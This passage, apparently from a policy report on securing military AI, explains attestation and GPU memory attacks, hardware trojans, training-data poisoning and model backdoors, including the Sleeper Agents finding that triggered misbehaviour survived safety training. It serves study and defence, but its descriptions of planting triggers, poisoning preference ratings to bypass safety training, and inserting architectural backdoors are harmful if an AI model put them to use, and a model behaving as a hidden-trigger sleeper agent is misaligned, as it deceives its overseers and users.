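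3. The processor puts the measurement into a report and signs it with an attestation key, whose authority goes back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The customer, who may be on another continent, checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one.
5. If both are right, the customer sends the secrets, for example the key that decrypts the model weights.

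Steps 2 to 4 are attestation, in which a device produces a cryptographic report of its hardware and the software it is running. Intel sells this kind of protection as SGX and TDX, and AMD as SEV-SNP. These products protect the processor and main memory, but language models run mostly on GPUs. NVIDIA added a GPU version with its Hopper generation, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

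Attestation works only if the attestation key stays secret. Anyone who obtains the key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection, and the customer cannot tell that report from a genuine one. A genuine report identifies the software and confirms the chip's origin, but it doesn't show that the circuitry is free of trojans or that the model's answers are right. An accelerator with Warnecke and colleagues' trojan could presumably pass attestation, since the trojan leaves the software and the model file unchanged.

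### Physical attacks on attestation

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device between a server's memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons (*TEE.fail*, 2026). The attacker must also control the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

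The weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repetitions and use them to work out a secret. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. They could then sign attestation reports for any machine. They also ran AI workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation, and presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. The GPU's protection relies on the processor beside it, so they did not have to break the GPU itself.

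Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel said the same of its own products and told the researchers that a processor update could not change the memory encryption. These responses are consistent with the limits both companies had stated in their technical documents before the attack. But many customers use confidential computing because they don't trust whoever owns the building, and Chuang and colleagues found several commercial services that relied on protection the chipmakers had never offered.

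In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) published *DDRop*, a successor to TEE.fail that uses a device built from $159 of parts, excluding labour and development. TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, whereas DDRop makes the memory silently discard some of what the processor writes. The processor later reads the old data and accepts it, because the encryption keeps data secret but doesn't show whether it is current. On Intel TDX, the researchers forged attestation so that a virtual machine containing a backdoor passed as a trusted one. They could also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's chips.

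DDRop requires physical access to the server only once and briefly, after which the attacker can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to get that access: insiders at the data centre, tampering during delivery, and government compulsion. Tampering during delivery is a particular problem for a military, because guarding the building offers no protection against a device that arrives inside the server. Unlike a trojan inside a chip, the device could be found by a technician who opens the server and knows what to look for.

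Guarding the servers still helps a good deal. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and an earlier attack, Battering RAM, to the same repetitive encryption and concludes that only new hardware can correct it. But it points out that an attacker has to fit a device to the machine. Servers in tightly guarded data centres are therefore harder to attack. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers verify a server's location, or accept reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure places. Such a list is awkward for a public cloud with customers all over the world, but a defence ministry that already keeps an inventory of its classified servers could adopt it fairly easily.

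### Attacks that need no physical access

A locked room is less useful against attacks that run entirely in software, and researchers published several in 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack, disclosed in September, that lets someone who controls the server's management software read and change protected memory on AMD machines or forge valid attestation reports. A third attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

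All of these attackers already have high privileges on the server, but the attacks still matter because confidential computing exists to stop such attackers. If it fails against a hostile administrator, the customer must trust the administrator again. Software attacks are easier to defend against in one respect, because a chipmaker can often issue a patch.

Attestation can also fail even when every chip works as designed. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested connections, which combine an attestation report with an encrypted link. The protocol checks what software a server runs but not where the server is. An attacker can divert the connection so the customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts the data for a compromised one. The researchers tested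 seven ways of tying the report to the link, and none prevented the diversion.

### Faults in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading one row repeatedly and rapidly can drain charge from the rows beside it until some of their bits flip. Deliberately causing these flips is called a Rowhammer attack. Researchers have known about this weakness in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. It is a design flaw in the sense used above, because nobody put it there on purpose.

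*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker can flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a popular workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. GPUs had seemed harder to attack this way because their memory responds more slowly and refreshes its charge more often. The attack flipped only eight bits in the memory tested, but a flip in the wrong place can multiply one of a model's weights enormously. A single flip cut the accuracy of each of five image recognition models by between 56 and 80 percentage points, to below 1%. An operator would soon notice a model that bad, so the attack is better suited to making a model unusable than to quietly misleading its users. However, earlier research had shown that carefully chosen flips can also plant a backdoor.

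NVIDIA responded by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), which was off in the GPUHammer tests. With ECC on, the memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data, so the card can repair one flipped bit and detect two. In a July 2025 notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA pointed out that the researchers themselves had found ECC effective, which was correct at the time. ECC slows the card and uses some memory, so some users leave it off.

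The attacks then improved quickly. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, took control of the whole host computer, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off. GPUHammer had produced 16. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, which is more than ECC can repair.

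On an A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on average. Each error stops all work on the card until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. After nine such errors in one memory bank, the card reports itself as defective. Losing cards this way would hurt an organisation already short of accelerators, as the Pentagon's AI chief says his department is. Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the host computer while the card's ECC was on, partly because three bit flips in one block can pass as valid data. They told NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

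These results have limits that matter for military use. The attacker has to run code on the same GPU as the victim, either as another customer sharing the card or through a malicious program that someone has installed. The four cards tested in GPUThor all use GDDR6 memory, whereas the largest data-centre accelerators, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory. Laboratory tests have flipped bits in high-bandwidth memory too, but the attacks on NVIDIA cards described here do not establish that a data-centre accelerator is vulnerable in practice. GPUThor advises against sharing a card between customers and recommends monitoring the error counters and restricting untrusted code.

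A classified data centre can follow that advice more easily than a public cloud because its operators know who its users are. Imported software is still a risk, because a package like torchtriton, the fake PyTorch component, would run with an ordinary user's rights, and GPUThor requires only those rights.

### When an enemy may hold the machine

The conclusions differ for a server that an armed force guards and one it may lose. In a guarded building, attestation is still worth having because it makes theft harder for a remote intruder and catches many mistakes, such as a server running the wrong software version. Because of the 2026 software attacks, the force has to install fixes promptly and should not rely on attestation alone.

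Once an enemy has had a machine for an afternoon, the force should assume that the enemy can read any secrets it held and that a valid attestation report from it proves nothing. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks cost less than many drones, and their designers wanted to show that hobbyists could afford them. A foreign intelligence service has better equipment and can keep a captured machine indefinitely. If a lost machine reconnects to the network, the force should refuse it even if its credentials are perfect.

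This also affects what to put on the machine beforehand. Chuang and colleagues extracted a master key that every computer in one commercial network shared, so a single compromised machine exposed the whole network. Giving each device its own key limits the damage. The researchers attacked servers, and their results do not carry over directly to the small boards inside drones, which have different memory and protections. Still, there is little reason to trust a cheap board in enemy hands more than a server processor designed for confidential computing.

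Chipmakers are beginning to protect some products against physical attack. Amir (2026) reported in November, in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon. Such protection may make an attack slower and more expensive. A week's delay is enough to protect a drone's mission plan that is worthless after a day, but not model weights that stay in service for years.

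### From trusted foundries to measured evidence

The Pentagon's older approach to untrustworthy chips was to control the factory. Its Trusted Foundry Program began as an arrangement with IBM, which made chips for military equipment in the United States under government security rules. In 2007 the Pentagon opened the program to other suppliers, partly to increase competition and partly to cover more of the supply chain, since an untrusted firm can still package a chip made in a trusted foundry.

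The trusted foundry program depended on companies with other customers and plans. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, which was owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund. Three years later, GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes. Military orders are a very small part of the world chip market and cannot by themselves pay for a leading factory. A trusted foundry can make chips for radios or missile guidance, but a military that wants current AI accelerators has to buy them from commercial production lines.

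From about 2020, Pentagon officials moved towards an approach called quantifiable assurance. They stopped treating a supplier's accreditation as sufficient proof and began to look for measurements of the chip itself and of the process that made it. Engineers may compare the finished circuit with the design, test samples from each batch, and record who handled the design files. Because this evidence can vary in strength, programme officials can ask for more of it when a failure would be more serious. Legal bans on chips from certain Chinese companies follow the older approach, because they depend on who made the chip.

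Relying on measured evidence is the more realistic policy for accelerators, but Warnecke and colleagues' trojan would be hard to detect this way because it hardly changes the accelerator's size, speed or accuracy. Without a clean chip for comparison, none of those measurements would reveal it. They concluded that security-critical machine learning needs a trusted production facility, which the Pentagon had found it could not sustain for the most advanced chips. Even a trusted factory would not be enough, because it would reproduce any trojan already present in a circuit block bought from another supplier.

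A possible compromise is to buy the powerful parts commercially and make only the base they sit on at a trusted factory. Many advanced processors now consist of several small chips, called chiplets, mounted on a shared base that carries signals between them. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes a design in which the base also restricts those signals, for instance by blocking an untrusted chiplet from copying keys into shared memory. The base can be made with 65 or 90 nanometre processes, which are old and cheap enough for a domestic factory. This design should work well against data theft by a chiplet. It would do much less against a chiplet that swaps 30 weights internally and then sends a wrong answer through the proper channel, because the base checks only where data goes and can't detect a misclassified image.

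## Sabotaged training data and hidden backdoors in models

A model running on a sound chip can still misclassify an image if someone interfered with its training. Data poisoning means corrupting training data to change what a model learns. Some attackers only want to degrade the model, while others want to create a model backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

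Suppose a dishonest labeller works on the images for the surveillance drone's model. The labeller edits an orange square onto the roof of each truck in a few hundred pictures and deletes the boxes that mark these trucks as vehicles. The model still learns to find trucks from the other images, but it also learns to ignore any truck with an orange square on its roof. It passes its acceptance test because no truck in the test images has a square on its roof. The enemy can then hide its trucks from the model by painting orange squares on their roofs.

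### Telling a backdoor from other faults

An adversarial example, an image with small changes calculated to make a model err, can make the drone miss the same truck even if nobody has sabotaged the model. Training a replacement on clean data would remove a backdoor, but the new model would have adversarial examples of its own. Decoys and camouflage also work on models that nobody has tampered with.

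Ordinary errors are harder to separate from backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model picks up by accident. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the model may come to depend on the grass. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger, and an inspector may be unable to tell the two apart. (A trojan in this sense is a model backdoor, not a hardware trojan.)

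A downloaded model file may also contain malicious code that runs when someone opens it. This code attacks the computer and may leave the model's answers unchanged. Ordinary security tools can look for it. Reese and colleagues report that such files have turned up in public model repositories. They know of no hidden trigger in use outside research, and they found no coordinated attack when they ran TrojAI's detectors on models from repositories. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the same detectors did badly on large language models in the programme's own tests.

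### How a backdoor gets in

Training data gives attackers the most ways to compromise a model. Some large datasets are spread over many web domains, and when a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve altered files to developers who still trust the address. A study led by Norway's defence research institute, *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), suggests two simpler methods. An attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular sharing site, or bribe a company that labels data.

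Checking the labels does not catch every poisoned example. The TrojAI test team planted backdoors in detectors of malicious PDF files by adding a trigger only to harmless training files, which kept their correct labels. The detectors learned to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless, so an attacker could get a malicious file past them by adding the trigger to it.

A trigger can also be an event. In another TrojAI experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a green target and avoid a red obstacle while other objects wandered about. The testers trained the vehicle to head for the obstacle when those objects took up flanking or tailing positions. An enemy could set off this kind of backdoor by driving in formation, without touching the vehicle's software or sensors.

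A developer who starts from a pretrained model inherits whatever its maker put in it. Early experiments on image classifiers showed that a backdoor can survive when a developer retrains the model for a new task. An attacker who can edit the model file may not need to train anything. Reese and colleagues describe a method called BadEdit, which planted backdoors in two language models by altering their weights directly. It used only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and in many tests the trigger worked nearly every time. A related method used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger, which a filter that looks for odd words would miss.

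Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, gives an attacker another chance to sabotage the model, even if the original was clean. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, which a foreign intelligence service could infiltrate. Vendors also train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues cite, researchers mislabelled about 5% of these ratings, which trained models of up to 13 billion parameters to ignore their safety training when a prompt contained a secret phrase.

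The remaining route is the model's architecture, the plan of which calculations it performs and in what order. An attacker can add a small branch that checks each input for the trigger and overrides the model's answer when it finds one. The branch works whatever values the weights take, so retraining doesn't remove it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean images. The architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time, while the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 2%.

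Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of most of their work because they expected a buyer to spot them. Most models follow published designs, and the buyer can ask a supplier to justify any difference. This may be too optimistic, since in a user study cited by Childress and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. An attacker can also insert the branch later through the compiler, which converts a finished model to run on a particular chip. For the drone, this conversion happens after the contractor has trained the model, so a review of the original design would miss the change. Protect AI, a security company, has flagged public models that contain suspicious branches, but nobody has publicly shown that any of them can be triggered.

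### Poisoning with 250 documents

In earlier experiments on language models, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would have to plant an implausible number of documents to poison a large model. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other bodies tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

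Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

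Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was intended to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

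The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size acquired the backdoor and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may be why the extra clean text did not protect them.

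The pattern held in smaller experiments with other backdoors. The researchers taught a half-trained open model, Pythia, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The fine-tuned model behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned only on clean data.

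The experiments by Souly and colleagues do not show that 250 web pages are enough to take control of ChatGPT. The documents would first have to get past the vendor's data filters. After pretraining, a vendor trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive that. When they continued training Pythia on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also tested only narrow behaviours, in models that are small by current commercial standards. It remains unclear whether a backdoor that makes a model leave one bridge out of a summary would need more examples.

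Other research on whether backdoors survive later training has had mixed results. "Sleeper Agents" describes experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave after a trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models, and sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. Those researchers did not plant the backdoors through pretraining data, but another team did so by poisoning 0.1% of the data. Three of its four kinds of backdoor survived later training, while the fourth, which was meant to make the model answer harmful requests, was less persistent.

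Souly and colleagues show that a vendor cannot count on the size of its dataset to dilute poisoned documents. A larger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert the same 250 documents.

### The TrojAI tests

The TrojAI program started in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It addressed the situation of a buyer who receives a finished model and knows little or nothing about its training data. The test team, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. Research teams submitted software to detect backdoors, and NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen.

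The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually by comparing them with those of models known to be clean. It is fast, but it works less well as models grow and the traces of a backdoor make up a smaller share of the weights. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour, searching for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer. If adding a very small patch makes the model label almost any picture a "bird", someone may have trained it to respond to that patch. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis but was arguably more successful.

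NIST scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the best scores for trigger inversion, except in the last row, which covers all submitted detectors.

| Models tested | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020 to 2022 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
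| Smaller language models, 2021 to 2022 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors, 2022 to 2023 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Simulated agents in a grid world, 2023 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00, on only 12 models |
| Large language models, October 2024 | Below 0.6, on 136 models |

The object detection scores are the most relevant to the surveillance drone, and they are good, but a buyer would probably do worse in practice. The research teams had example models, clean and backdoored, that NIST had made in the same way as the hidden ones, and their detectors often did worse on models from other rounds. A defence ministry with one model from one contractor has no such examples.

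False alarms are a further problem because real backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it will probably flag the backdoored one, along with about 100 clean ones. Analysts would have to investigate all of these to find the backdoor, and some of the clean models would contain natural trojans that look much like deliberate backdoors.

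A method called BAIT contributed a good deal to the perfect score on large language models in April 2024. It looks for the attacker's intended output rather than the trigger. A backdoored model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence will tend to complete it when given the first word, so BAIT tries each word in the model's vocabulary as a starting point and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to what follows. In a wider trial on 125 language models, it averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods. But BAIT depends on the attacker wanting a particular piece of text, so it would probably do much worse against a backdoor that makes a model leave something out.

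The April round also required every backdoor to work at least 95% of the time. When testers later tried the four best detectors on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, with the worst close to guessing. In an earlier round with smaller language models, weaker backdoors had made little difference to the results. An attacker who can trigger a widely used model many times may need a backdoor to work only occasionally, and may need fewer poisoned examples to plant it. Reese and colleagues call the largest models an unsolved security challenge, and the October 2024 scores support that view.

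Finding a backdoor is also easier than removing it. One TrojAI method, called Selective Amnesia, trains a model on random labels to erase both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean dataset. To score such repairs, the programme multiplied the proportional fall in the attack's success rate by the share of normal accuracy the model kept. A repair that cuts the success rate from 100% to 10% and keeps 95% of the accuracy scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Several methods did well on this measure, but none could guarantee that the backdoor was entirely gone.

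### Detection when the trigger is in the data

A defender who still has the poisoned data is much better placed. In work presented at a military communications conference in May 2026, Høyheim and colleagues studied a model that reads summaries of network connections and labels each as harmless or malicious. They poisoned its training data so that a particular time-to-live value made an attack look harmless. Time-to-live is a number in each packet that limits how many times routers may forward the packet, and an attacker can easily set this value.

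Their method looks at why the model reached each decision:

1. They run the data through the model and calculate how much each of its 121 input features contributed to each answer.
2. Software groups the connections by their pattern of contributions.
3. They compare each group with the largest one, which should represent normal behaviour. A group in which a single feature has an abnormal influence is suspicious.
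4. An analyst examines that group and decides whether the cause is a backdoor or an honest quirk of the data.
5. If it is a backdoor, they cut the connections that carry the suspicious feature into the network's first layer along the paths that the trigger uses.

The repair needs no retraining, and Høyheim and colleagues report that it removed the backdoor without harming results on normal traffic. The analyst also sees which feature caused the alarm, which is more useful to a security team than a suspicion score alone.

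Their network had only about 10,500 weights, however, and the method needs data in which the trigger appears often enough, though 1% of the records was sufficient in their experiments. An armed force that trained its own model on a poisoned public dataset still has those records and could use the method, but one that bought the finished model probably doesn't have them. Probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it works, have a similar limitation. In TrojAI they recognised an active backdoor very well, with a median AUC of 0.993, but the testers had built them from examples of the trigger.

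### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical method. They imagine a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company delivers the model but keeps a secret key, which lets it slightly alter any input to change the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the model from an honestly trained one.

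"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results about a company that trains a model for a customer. The results differ in what the customer can see. In one, the customer can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The company can then backdoor any model by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature can be hidden in tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of a number, and the model changes its answer when the check finds a valid one. If the signature scheme is secure, the customer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing some inputs with valid signatures doesn't help the customer make new ones.

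In the other result, the customer sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this backdoor is undetectable for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen units. The proof for the Fourier model assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the network assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random graph.

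The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist, but attackers may not always build them. The stronger result does not cover large language models or the deep networks in drones. It also assumes that the attacker runs the training, whereas a dishonest labeller controls only some of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, and TrojAI's detectors found most of the ordinary backdoors in image models.

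Kaneko (2026) has since proved, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, that if a backdoor's trigger rule reaches a model only through the labels of its training data, the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. If training can teach the rule to the model, a defender can learn it by running the same training on a similar set of labelled examples, using no more examples than the attacker did. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but stayed hidden from the defender.

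Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. The theorem covers working out the full rule behind them, so that the defender can block new variations, but does not explain how to discover that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who alter the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. Together, the two theorems suggest that a buyer should worry more about who trained the model and who could edit the file than about who contributed data. A clean scan cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled and dishonest trainer.

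A buyer can reduce this risk without having to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers used in training and demand mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, though such proofs take much more computing than the training. The buyer can also add random noise to each input, which may destroy the trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the trigger to survive it. A few more rounds of training are less promising, because an attacker can build the signature backdoor to persist through them.

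### What random testing can rule out

In most acceptance tests, the buyer runs the model on a large sample of inputs and counts the failures. Suppose the drone's model passes all 3,000 random tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the buyer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests with no failures is 3 divided by *n*.

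This is useful information about ordinary errors, provided the test images resemble those the drone will capture in service. Even so, a 0.1% failure rate isn't negligible. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, and the model would fail on 108 of them.

Random testing is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a billion, the chance that a million random tests include it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the buyer would need about 3 billion tests, each with a known correct answer. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary inputs, random tests will never reveal it.

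A low failure rate in random tests would mislead a buyer, because the enemy doesn't choose inputs at random. A sabotaged model might fail on one image in a billion during testing and on every image of a truck painted with the trigger during an attack. Random tests estimate how often a model fails by accident, so a buyer worried about sabotage has to search for failures deliberately, for example by trigger inversion or by giving a hostile test team the model and time to attack it.

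### Asking where the data came from

Because testing has limits, the provenance of a model and its data (their recorded origin and history) matters more. In guidance published in about 2022 on supply chain risks in machine learning, the Office of the US Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) treats data as a critical component in its own right. ODNI says an organisation should know where its data came from, how people collected and transformed it, and whether an adversary could have altered it at any stage. For a pretrained model, the organisation should also know how its makers trained it, on what data, and who had access to the model.

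These are sensible questions, and they cover the places where an attacker could plant most of the backdoors described above. An investigator who asked them would look into the drone contractor's labelling firm, for instance. But the five-page guidance doesn't explain how to get the answers. A ministry can audit a labelling firm it pays, but the vendor of a commercial language model holds most of the model's records, and if it collected its training text from the open web, it may not know who wrote it.

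## Dependence on suppliers and the legal meaning of supply chain risk

The vendor that holds a model's training records also decides what the next version will refuse to do and whether to sell it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went to court over whether this power can make a supplier a "supply chain risk".

### Three problems with one name

People use "supply chain risk" to mean sabotage by an adversary, the failure of a supplier, or a supplier's power to restrict or withdraw its product. All three could affect the surveillance drone. A dishonest labeller could sabotage its model by teaching it to ignore trucks with orange squares. The labelling firm could go bankrupt without anyone intending harm, leaving nobody to label new footage. The company behind the pretrained model could forbid its use for choosing targets, which would keep the air force from using the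 product as it wants even though the model works and the company is healthy. A supplier can impose such a restriction through a contract, by training the model to refuse, or by switching off a service.

Sabotage, supplier failure and supplier restrictions call for largely different remedies. A buyer inspects and tests for sabotage, and keeps spares and a second source in case a supplier fails. It can guard against restrictions by negotiating better terms or holding its own copy of the product. Testing doesn't help much with restrictions, because suppliers usually impose them openly.

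### What the two statutes cover

Two US laws let officials exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk, and they define the term differently. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Judge Rita Lin quotes its definition in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The definition covers the possibility that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system in order to spy on it or to deny, disrupt or degrade its use.

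The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition covers the danger that "any person" could sabotage a product, deliberately build harmful functions into it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to interfere with its use. The D.C. Circuit quoted this definition in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

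| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology, and the information on it |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Main safeguard | An explanation to committees of Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in an emergency |
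| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws plainly cover sabotage, but they do not seem to cover a supplier's failure, such as bankruptcy, because both definitions require someone to do something to the product.

It is hard to say whether a limit that a vendor openly builds into its own model counts as a supply chain risk. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy working in secret, but "any person" includes a friendly American company, and "manipulate" could describe such a limit. However, "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and lawyers often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it.

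### The contract terms in dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

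That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without human control, and that surveillance law predated what AI had made possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

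Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that invoking the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while designating the company a supply chain risk would have implied that it was a threat to national security.

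Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit that there were two designations, one under each statute, so the company had to sue in two courts.

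The ban on all commerce did not last, and government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. They also said the designation under the older law would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

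### The arguments

The government's case starts from the premise that it is hard to know what a model will do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in the memorandum behind the designation under the older law that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic openly trains its own principles into Claude. Government lawyers argued that it could train further limits into a later version without telling anyone, and that a commander might discover them during an operation.

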